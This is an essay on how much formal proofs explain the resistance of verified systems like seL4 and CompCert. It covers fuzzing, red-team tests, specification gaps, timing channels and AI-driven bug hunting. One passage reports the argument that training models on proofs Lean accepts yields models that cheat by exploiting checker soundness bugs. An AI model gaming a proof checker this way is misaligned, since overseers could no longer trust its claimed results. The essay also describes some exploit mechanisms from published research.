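The programs Csmith generated in 2011 contained no floating-point numbers, strings, unions (which store different types of data in the same memory), recursive functions, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory. The six CPU-years of testing therefore provide no direct evidence about how CompCert handled these features. The lack of floating-point code is an important gap because programs that might justify a verified compiler, such as aircraft control software, often depend on floating-point arithmetic. Yang later added unions to Csmith.

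The tests of CompCert were narrower still, because Yang had to restrict Csmith to C features that CompCert could compile. He doesn't list the features he removed. According to Leroy's notes for version 1.7, CompCert then had no true 64-bit integers and supported bit-fields only if the user turned on an option. Regehr later guessed that CompCert was the only existing C compiler that could translate a million Csmith programs correctly, but added that it would fail such a certification test because it would reject some of them.

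Even in the C features that Csmith generates, bugs can remain after it stops finding them. In 2011, the developers of Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, fixed bugs in two of its components until Csmith found no more. Their *We have a Csmith-proof framework* (2011) says that during the same period they were also fixing bugs that Csmith had not found, and that being "Csmith-proof" is a moving target.

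The proof of CompCert's verified passes covers many programs that Csmith never generated, but only if the formal definition of C gives those programs a meaning. If the definition leaves out a legitimate feature, any program that uses that feature counts as undefined, and the theorem places no limits on what the compiler produces for it. Campbell and his colleagues found such an omission in their executable version of Clight's definition. It involved function pointers, which Csmith could not generate in 2011, so testing with Csmith then would not have exposed it.

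## How much of the resistance came from the proofs

The red team couldn't escape from the camera's partition, and Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimizer, but neither result by itself shows that the proofs were responsible. The table lists other features of these cases that could explain the results.

| Possible explanation | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Small size | seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and CompCert is far smaller than GCC |
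| Few features | The rebuilt quadcopter lacked part of its waypoint navigation, and CompCert has simpler optimizations than GCC |
| Memory-safe languages | Developers wrote most of the new aircraft components in Ivory |
| Isolation by design | The camera software had no direct channel to the flight computer |
| Added authentication | The rebuilt aircraft rejected unauthenticated commands |
| Limited attacker time | The main assessments lasted six weeks each |
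| Weak search | Csmith generated only some kinds of C program |

### Protections that arrived together

The HACMS researchers could not measure what each protection contributed, because they changed so much at once. By the summer of 2015, they had added seL4, partitions, new components written in Ivory and new authentication code to the helicopter. The red team failed against this combination, but that doesn't show which parts were necessary.

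A few of the tests reveal more about how much the proofs contributed. The red team stole the unprotected quadcopter's keys through its camera software even though, according to McKenna, the flight-control interface and the encryption and authentication component were already secure. Authentication without isolation was therefore not enough. Partitions blocked this attack, but an unverified kernel with the same partitions would probably have blocked it too, since the attackers had exploited a flaw in the camera software, not in a kernel.

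A verified kernel isn't enough by itself, since seL4 added no security while all of the helicopter's old software ran in one virtual machine. The Phase 1 quadcopter resisted radio attacks without seL4, so memory-safe code with good authentication can be enough against an attacker who doesn't already control software on board.

Software written in a memory-safe language can still have memory flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found one when they told it to look for security flaws. It was in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The developers had used a memory-safe language, but such languages let programmers switch off the checks in places, because code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses.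 The flaw was in one of those places, and it let a malicious virtual machine write to the host program's memory. The model failed to build a working attack from it. Still, an attacker in the helicopter's camera partition was also inside a virtual machine and would have looked for this kind of flaw.

### Linux's worst flaws on a different kernel

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to separate the effect of design from that of proof through a theoretical analysis. They took all 115 critical Linux kernel vulnerabilities on record in late 2017 and asked what each would do if the same functions ran on a microkernel. For each flaw, they judged whether an attacker could still harm a hypothetical bug-free application that needs a network, storage and a display. Two of them assessed each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little documentation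 to classify.

| Effect of moving to a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the application, even if the kernel is unverified | 33 | 29% |
| Harmless only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only disable one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless USB devices, where a specially made packet could overwrite kernel memory. On a microkernel, the driver couldn't reach that memory. One of the 12 was a mistake in how some Nexus phones handled memory pages. Every kernel has to manage these, so a microkernel could contain the same mistake unless someone had proved its code correct. One of the last five was in a touchscreen driver and let an attacker replace the phone's boot software and take control before any kernel started.

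By this estimate, design makes 95 of the 112 classified flaws less than critical without any proof. Verification then deals with 12 of the remaining 17, which matter out of proportion to their number because an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore every partition.

Biggs and his co-authors belong to the group that developed seL4, and they assessed a system that nobody had built. They also assumed that application developers would take full advantage of the isolation, for example by encrypting files to protect them from a compromised file system. Crediting verification with preventing all 12 flaws may overstate its value, since a small, carefully written kernel might have avoided them without a proof. But protection against the other 95 depends on the microkernel enforcing its boundaries correctly, and unverified microkernels sometimes fail to do so. In his 2026 article *seL4*, Gernot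 Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels.

Smaller kernels tend to have fewer bugs. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which gives 10 to 30 bugs for a kernel of 10,000 lines and tens of thousands for Linux. But an attacker may need only one. seL4's small size made its proof practical, but did not make the code correct. Before the proof was finished, the verifiers found 144 bugs in its C code that testing and early use had missed, which is more than the rule predicts.

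### Two million random programs

For CompCert, the evidence comes from comparing it with other compilers under the same fuzzer. Regehr tested CompCert again after it had gained a function inliner, a better register allocator and 64-bit integers, and compared its output with that of recent development versions of GCC and Clang, both with their optimizers turned off.

He first ran a million Csmith programs through CompCert 2.0 without inlining. CompCert made no errors, while GCC miscompiled one program. A few weeks later, after GCC's developers had fixed that bug, he ran another million through CompCert 2.1 with heavy inlining. This time neither CompCert nor the two unverified compilers made an error, so software without proofs can also survive a fuzzer.

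Regehr therefore asked, "Why CompCert?" His main answer was that it generates better code than GCC or Clang do with their optimizers off. Users can turn the optimizers on, but he expected that GCC and Clang would then miscompile a few programs in every million. He had evidence from another experiment, reported in *Are Compilers Getting More or Less Reliable?*, in which he compiled 100,000 random programs at several optimization levels and got wrong code three times from GCC and seven times from Clang. GCC's developers fixed their bugs within days, and GCC produced no wrong code for the next 100,000 programs.

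Unverified optimizers have since improved further. *CSMITHEDGE*, by Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, quotes a 2019 tweet in which Regehr reported running a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a miscompilation. The paper calls a compiler "immune" to a fuzzer when the fuzzer's programs rarely or never trigger the remaining bugs. One reason is that Csmith's safety checks on arithmetic can prevent some optimizations from applying. Even-Mendoza and her colleagues built a version that sometimes relaxes Csmith's safety rules, then uses other tools to discard programs with undefined behaviour. It found seven new miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler, although intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had found none.

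Even a poor compiler can quickly be improved until fuzzers stop finding bugs in it. Regehr (2026) tested a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude, which at first miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by the fuzzer Csmith. He used another fuzzer, YARPGen, to find bugs and had OpenAI's Codex fix them. After 11 fixes, the compiler passed about 200,000 tests from each fuzzer. Regehr still had no doubt that it contained more bugs of the same basic kind, in parts of C that the fuzzers don't cover.

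Csmith never found a wrong-code bug in CompCert's verified optimizer, whereas the other compilers passed after their developers had removed the bugs that fuzzers found. Small size can't fully explain this, because Yang and colleagues also found wrong-code bugs in TCC, the Tiny C Compiler, and several in CompCert's own small front end.

The best evidence that the proof made a difference may be a comment Leroy left under Regehr's article. Support for 64-bit integers had added many new cases throughout CompCert, and Csmith found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" where the compiler stopped with an internal error. These were ordinary programming mistakes, but they made CompCert fail to compile a program, which its theorem allows, rather than compile it wrongly, which the theorem rules out. Careful programming or simple optimizations might have reduced both kinds of failure, but would not explain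 why only the first kind appeared.

### What a million clean tests can show

Suppose a compiler miscompiles a random Csmith program with probability *p*. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

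Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a million clean tests, the bound is three failures per million programs.

This is too coarse to distinguish the compilers in Regehr's first run. GCC failed once in a million programs, so the same method gives it an upper bound of about 4.7 failures per million, against 3 for CompCert. If all three compilers had been equally reliable, a single failure would still have occurred in one of the other two compilers two times out of three. LLVM 2.8, which miscompiled about two programs per million in the Utah group's earlier experiment, would compile a million programs without a failure about one time in seven.

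Longer test runs lower the upper bound on the failure rate slowly. A tester would need three billion tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion. At the 200,000 tests a night that Regehr managed in 2026, that would take about 41 years.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the rule also requires the trials to be independent and have a constant probability of failure. That probability depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the program. Bishop (2002) lists three factors that determine a program's observed reliability: the number of faults, their size and location among the possible inputs, and how often users supply each input. Testing with a million Csmith programs therefore gives a bound for programs that Csmith generates, but not for flight software full of floating-point arithmetic, which Csmith did not generate in 2011.

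An attacker changes the distribution of inputs completely. FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, gives each slice of a frame a 16-bit number and reserves 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a few slices, so a tester could play millions of ordinary videos without a failure and correctly conclude that the failure rate for such videos is tiny. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that the last one gets the reserved number and the program writes outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw dates from 2010 and that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Mythos Preview found it.

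The rule doesn't work for red teams either, because testers learn from each attempt, so their attacks aren't independent draws with a constant chance of success. There have also been very few assessments. Even if the tests of seL4's isolation in 2015, 2017 and 2021 were three independent trials, three failed attacks would be compatible with a 63% chance of success each time.

### A flaw that lasted 27 years

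OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code for security, has no correctness proof. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

The flaw was in a feature that OpenBSD added in 1998. When some data gets lost on the way, the receiver can report which later ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini and colleagues explain how three small faults combined:

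1. The code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless.
2. If one report closed the only gap on the list and also revealed a new one, the code tried to attach the new entry to the entry it had just deleted. It then wrote through a null pointer, which crashed the machine. This seemed impossible, because the range would have to start both at or below the old gap's start and above the highest byte acknowledged so far.
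3. The code compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another and looking at the sign. If an attacker put the start about 2³¹ away from the real data, both subtractions overflowed and both conditions came out true.

A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

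This code had a clean record for 27 years, the kind people cite as evidence of security, because nobody had searched well enough. Trying to prove that the code never writes through a null pointer would have exposed the flaw, because the proof requires showing that the two conditions can't both be true, and for 32-bit numbers they can. A different design would also have limited the damage. On seL4, TCP code runs outside the kernel, so the same flaw would have crashed only the networking component.

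The aircraft tests and the original Csmith study predate models like Mythos Preview, so they provide little evidence of how the unproved parts of those systems would fare now. Even if a stronger attacker fails, a system may still have flaws. Mythos Preview found remotely reachable bugs in the Linux kernel, for example, but could not exploit them because of Linux's other defences.

### An experiment that would separate proof from design

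To find out what the proof adds, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. They could build four versions of one aircraft's mission computer:

| | Verified kernel | Unverified kernel |
|---|---|---|
| **All software in one partition** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Separate partitions** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four would have the same components, programming languages and authentication. The unverified kernel would need to be about as small as seL4 and offer the same functions. The version of seL4 from just before the proof of its C code would be a good choice, because it still had the bugs that the proof later exposed. Several red teams, starting with full control of the camera software, would attack each version without knowing which kernel it had. The researchers would record how long each team took to reach the flight controls.

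If teams broke out of version 4 but not version 3, the proof would explain version 3's resistance. If both versions held equally well, the partitions would explain the result, at least against attackers of that strength.

The researchers would also need to know how good the teams were at finding flaws. They could plant isolation flaws in some copies of the unverified kernel and count how many the teams found. If the teams found nine out of ten, a similar flaw in the verified kernel would have had only about a 10% chance of escaping them. If they found only one out of ten, their failure against version 3 would mean very little.

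A similar experiment on a compiler would take much less work. Whenever CompCert's developers wrote a new optimization, they could save a copy before starting the proof, then run the same fuzzers on that copy and on the finished version. Any wrong-code bugs found only in the earlier copy would be ones the proof work had removed.

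## Faults found outside the proofs

The faults people find in verified systems lie outside what the proofs cover. A specification may be too weak, or the code around the verified part may be wrong. The proof may rely on a mistaken model of the hardware or the network, or on a verification tool that accepts invalid proofs. Sometimes the model leaves out an effect that attackers can use, such as how long an operation takes.

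| Where the fault lies | Documented case | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The specification of a server didn't forbid it to carry out one request twice | A faulty server passes verification |
| Unverified code around the verified part | An archive reader used a size from a file's header without checking it | A 156-byte file crashes the program |
| Model of the environment | Servers ran an algorithm for reliable networks on a network that can repeat messages | An old value replaces a newer one |
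| Verification tool | The core of the proof assistant Lean accepted a proof of a false statement | Anyone can "prove" anything |
| Effects outside the model | One program's use of memory changes how fast another program runs | Secrets leak between isolated programs |

The missing 16-bit limit in CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly was also a mistaken model, in that case of a processor.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

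A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single machine. The third, Chapar, stores values under keys and guarantees a weaker property called causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

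The researchers read the code, the specifications and the documentation, noted what each system assumed, and tested whether the assumptions held. Their fuzzer intercepted calls to the operating system and produced behaviour that is legal but rare. It repeated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it, and they did the same with bugs reported in unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on this, searching specifically for mistakes in the protocols, and found none. They did find 16 other bugs:

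| Layer | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, and most were ordinary mistakes. Verdi's shim assumed that one read from the network returns a client's whole request, but the network can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. The shim also used line breaks to separate commands without stopping clients from including them in their own text, so a client could insert extra commands. The server saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data.

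One of Chapar's bugs violated causal consistency, the property its developers had proved. Suppose client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first message again, and a server applies it, restoring "NA". Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first, so it sees the reply without the request. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar's servers used UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. The developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their proof, but the program they distributed ran on a network without those properties.

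Another bug was in code generated from a verified function. When a Verdi server falls behind, it fetches the requests it missed from the leader. The leader lists them using the function, which calls itself once for each request. Each call uses stack memory, so with more than 500,000 missing requests, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next leader in the same way. Verdi's proof doesn't account for stack memory, just as CompCert's assumes unlimited memory.

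For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports for four deployed, unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more users and came under a different kind of scrutiny. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, where the prototypes' bugs fell is hard to explain without the proofs, because the protocols were the most difficult part and the one the researchers most wanted to break. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

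### Specifications that demand too little

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to recognise repeated requests, although the server did. A client that gets no reply has to resend its request, because it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If the server doesn't recognise the copy, a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the server's protection against repeats by changing seven lines of the program, and the result still passed verification. They also combined the server's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combination allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value.

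IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and the property they proved, as they defined it, didn't include protection against repeated requests. They added a comment to the code saying so. Both sides agreed on what the theorem stated but disagreed about how a reader would interpret it, and a proof assistant can't settle that kind of disagreement.

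The specification bug in Chapar was in a test program meant to check that anyone who could see the message "Uploaded" could also see the photo it referred to. In the final check, the programmer mistakenly tested the message again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

One way to find such gaps is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. On three functions in IronFleet, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing requirement. That many attempts is practical for a computer, although a developer had to tell the tool which functions to try. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both verification and fuzzing, argues that testing specifications matters more now that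 language models write proofs. A proof checker rejects a model's bad proof, but it can't detect that the theorem being proved is the wrong one.

seL4 has a gap of this kind too. Programmers learn what its system calls do from a reference manual written in English. The proof shows that the C code follows the abstract specification, but nobody has proved that the specification matches the manual. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, came across this because another team had verified part of a library that runs on seL4. That team had to assume statements such as "if a signal is waiting, this call returns it and changes nothing else that the caller can see". The statements were plausible, but nobody had derived them from the specification.

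Calls that wait for another program are the hardest to verify. A program that asks for a signal may sleep until another sends one, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts in between. The proof has to show that none of these disturbs the sleeping program. According to Sison, no previous verification of an operating-system kernel had attempted this for such calls. By July 2026, the proofs were almost complete for a few calls. The work had uncovered missing theorems but no error in the kernel.

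### A fuzzer against a verified compression library

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by another agent, running Anthropic's Claude. The experimenter first deleted the theorems and the documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up.

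The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or about 105 million executions, along with tools that detect memory errors. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

- The archive parser, which reads ZIP headers, took the size of a compressed file from the header and asked for that much memory. A 156-byte archive that declared a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The parser had no theorems.
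- Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program, computed the memory for an array of *n* bytes as 24 + *n*. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them.

The overflow was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so it affected every Lean program that allocates such arrays, with or without a proof.

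The clean result for the library is less a test of the theorem than it seems. The theorem covers data that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker would send a file that no compressor ever produced. For such files, the protection against memory errors comes mainly from Lean, a memory-safe language. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, also credited Lean's type system.

### What the seL4 proofs still leave out

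seL4's known faults since 2009, such as those in its multicore version and its cache maintenance, have also been outside its proofs. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis*, points out another gap, which is how long the kernel takes. A proof that the kernel does the right thing doesn't show that it does so in time, and a car's braking software needs both. Researchers had worked out a bound on the kernel's longest execution time for an older version, and Sillitoe is reviving that analysis.

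Timing can also leak secrets. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small and much faster than main memory. A spy program can fill a cache with its own data, let a program that holds an encryption key run, and then measure how long it takes to read each piece of its data again. A slow read means that the other program pushed that piece out of the cache, which reveals which part of memory the other program used. If those accesses depend on the key, the timings reveal something about the key, even though the two programs share no memory and exchange no messages.

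Spectre, a family of attacks on modern processors, uses this channel to get stolen data out. Such attacks don't contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem, because the verification "has no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that secrets stay secret on a real processor, and the developers had stated this limit.

### Closing the timing channels

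*Time Protection* (2018), by Qian Ge and colleagues, proposed that operating systems should prevent these leaks in the same way that they already protect memory. The researchers built the mechanism into seL4 and measured it on Arm and x86 processors. It has three parts:

1. The kernel divides the large caches among programs. The address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go, so the kernel can give each program only addresses that lead to its own share.
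2. The caches and other buffers inside each core are too small to divide. The kernel empties them whenever it switches from one protected group of programs to another.
3. The switch itself can take longer if the previous program left more to clean up. If it takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, for example, the kernel always waits until 50 have passed before it starts the next program.

The measurements showed that this works only as far as the hardware supports it. Ge found that neither the x86 processor nor the two Arm processors had instructions to empty all the buffers inside a core, and some of these buffers couldn't be switched off either, so some channels remained that no operating system could close. The x86 processor could empty its smallest cache only by emptying all the others, which was too slow. Dividing the large caches also wastes memory, because the shares have a fixed size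 and position.

Researchers in Zürich and Sydney have since built the missing features into an open processor design based on RISC-V. One instruction empties everything inside the core and then waits until a set time, and the large cache can have partitions of different sizes. Sison reports that these features also made verification feasible. Without an instruction to empty a cache, the kernel would have to push out old data by loading new data, and proving that this works would require the manufacturer's exact rules for which data each cache discards.

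*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives a way to prove that a system has no timing leaks without modelling how fast every instruction runs. If a spying program's speed can depend only on hardware state that belongs to it or that the kernel has just reset, the other program can't affect that speed. The proof can then deal with which state each program can influence instead of with time, and this is the kind of question the existing confidentiality proof already covers.

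The proof has to track every address the kernel touches, because even reading data changes a cache. In the first attempt, which Sison (2026) describes in the talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, the team added a record of touched addresses to the abstract specification. This broke many older proofs that relied on certain operations leaving the state unchanged, because those operations now changed the record, in more than 125 places. After many repairs, more than 685 breakages remained. The C code also touches addresses that are not in the abstract specification, so a result about the specification would not automatically carry over to the code. A new approach has removed the main cause of the breakages, according to the talk's abstract (seL4 Summit, 2026), but the proof was unfinished as of September 2026.

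### Bugs in the tools that check proofs

Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet's tools could make a wrong program look verified. If the automated prover crashed, the verifier printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message about the crash. The program that managed the process stopped reading after the summary, so it accepted any code, even code that asserted something false. IronFleet's distribution included the wrong libraries for the prover, which did make it crash. Interrupting the verifier from the keyboard on Linux or macOS also produced a report that the files had passed. Neither bug was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs, and neither had caused a faulty server to pass verification.

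Fuzzing can find errors in a verification tool's reasoning. Donaldson reviews several such projects, beginning with one that tested Frama-C with Csmith and led Frama-C's developers to fix fifty bugs. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith by detecting undefined behaviour in programs that Csmith should never have generated.

The results also depended on how the testers used Csmith's programs. Cuoq (2011), in *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated*, describes a bug that appeared only when Frama-C issued a warning. At first he had used Frama-C only to execute valid programs, which trigger no warnings. He also found cases in which Frama-C and a compiler laid out the same data structure differently, although both layouts were allowed. An analysis that assumes one layout can be correct and still be of little use for a program compiled with the other.

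Donaldson and others have also fuzzed Dafny, the language in which most of IronFleet was written. Dafny verifies a program and then compiles it, so a compiler bug can produce an executable that lacks the properties the verifier proved. Code review won't reveal the fault because the source is correct.

Hardware companies use commercial equivalence checkers to confirm that a chip design matches a description in a programming language, and may approve the design on that basis. Donaldson and his colleagues built Equifuzz, a fuzzer for these checkers. It generates a complicated description that is equivalent to a trivial design by construction. If the correct output is always 5 and the checker reports a mismatch, with a counterexample in which the output is 7, it has failed to prove something true, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. The testers then ask it to prove that the output is always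 7. If it succeeds, it has proved something false. Equifuzz found bugs of both kinds in major commercial checkers, and the vendors have fixed them.

Despite this work, Donaldson writes that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous such bugs are in practice. A developer who accidentally writes an incorrect program would also have to run into a tool bug that hides that particular mistake. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, likewise describes errors in provers as much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong. Both arguments apply better to honest mistakes than to an author looking for a proof that the tool will wrongly accept.

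### False proofs in Lean and Rocq

The small trusted core of a proof assistant is also called a kernel. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in Lean's kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit that fault only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

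The other fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a mistake in how it handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers fixed the bug within an hour, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

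This proof also got past Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have the bug. But according to the release notes of Lean (2026), one proof could exploit both Lean's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, and Kumar had demonstrated this too. A second checker helps only if an attacker can't find a bug in each.

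Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, had a comparable fault. Rocq must reject functions that might never finish, since they can lead to contradictions. An entry in Red Hat's bug tracker describes how a flaw in that check let through a function whose value equals its own successor. Anything can be proved from *n* = *n* + 1, and Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed none for the resulting proof. The flaw appeared in version 8.20, and the developers fixed it in 9.2.0.

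Users can also widen the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses an option that lets Lean run compiled code as a step in a proof. For one text operation, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The security company combined the two results into a contradiction and "proved" the theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the extra reliance on the compiler appeared in Lean's list of assumptions, which users could check.

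In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two practitioners named Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes one that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Both expect more faults in Lean and expect AI systems to exploit them. Max argues that laboratories train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas replies that tricks that get past the kernel tend to look odd when checked another way. For instance, when someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

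### Testing what the proof leaves out

The HACMS red team failed to break isolation but found critical weaknesses in communications security, which the programme had largely left out. A sceptic could say that proofs merely lead attackers to look elsewhere. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues more broadly that the trusted part is still huge. Verifying a compiled program directly removes the need to trust the compiler, but it still relies on models of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. Keles would like people to say which properties they have verified instead of speaking of "formally verified software". He thinks this has become urgent because AI may have multiplied the amount of such software a thousandfold, whereas seL4 and CompCert went through years of peer review and use.

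However, the unproved part is smaller than the whole, its assumptions are on record, and testers can concentrate on it. In Fonseca's three systems, the code where the bugs occurred was typically a few hundred lines long. The researchers' testing toolkit, which does not check the verified code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though they built it after finding most of these, so it might do worse on new ones. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by seL4's developers, describes verification as a way to focus testing and review on the critical unverified code.

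Another reason to do most of the testing on unverified code at the edge is that one programming mistake there is enough to cause a failure. In a verified component, Fonseca and colleagues point out, a violation of the proved property requires a mistake in the program and a second mistake in the specification or the verifier that happens to conceal the first.

This reply works well for a shim layer or an archive parser, which a fuzzer can run millions of times. It depends on developers knowing what they have assumed, and Verdi's developers had not thought about stack memory. The reply works least well for the processor. Ge and colleagues could measure timing leaks on existing chips, but they couldn't inspect the hidden state that caused them, and where a chip could not clear that state, they couldn't close the leak they had found.

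## The cost of proving and the cost of searching since 2025

The seL4 and CompCert developers wrote their proofs, and outsiders carried out the main attacks, without help from language models. Since 2025, these models have made both writing proofs and searching for bugs much cheaper.

### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of AI agents that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, confirms them and writes patches. In a single run, it confirmed 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone who can already run an ordinary program on a machine take full control of it. The API cost of the run (the price of using the model) was $1.2 million.

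Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*, reports that the agents used an unreleased cybersecurity model and built a working exploit for each flaw. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives an average cost of $1,279 per exploit. People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

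The price per bug has changed less than one might expect, since the Utah group estimated in 2011 that each compiler bug cost less than $1,000. That estimate included salaries, which OpenAI's figure leaves out, but OpenAI's figure also covers an exploit and a patch for each flaw. The number of flaws found has changed more. Biggs and his co-authors had only 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities to analyse in late 2017, and one run now produces several times as many flaws, though the two counts use different criteria. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so next year's model might find flaws in a program where this year's finds none.

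The HACMS red team already had root access to the helicopter's Linux partition, so flaws like these would not have helped it get past seL4.

OpenAI searched only Linux, so its results don't show how well a verified kernel would withstand the same agents. The same budget would allow a far more thorough search of seL4, at about $120 for each of its roughly 10,000 lines, compared with a few cents for each of Linux's tens of millions. The AI attack on lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested verified code on a much smaller scale, and both bugs it found were outside what the theorems covered. If seL4 and CompCert follow the same pattern, AI searches should find bugs in places such as seL4's boot code and cache management, or in the unverified steps that print and assemble CompCert's output.

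### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Soon after Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". Proof writing suits language models because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) made this point in *Prediction*, where he forecast that AI would make verification cheap.

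In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a joint project with the verification company Theorem. Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. (Keles mentions a billion lines. But a typical proof has about 600,000, and 239 of those would come to some 143 million, which is much closer to Smith's figure.)

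Nobody had to write specifications for these libraries. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so each came with at least one fuzz harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes from the fuzzer to the library. For `store`, the harness could be a single line that calls the function with the bytes and the number of bytes.

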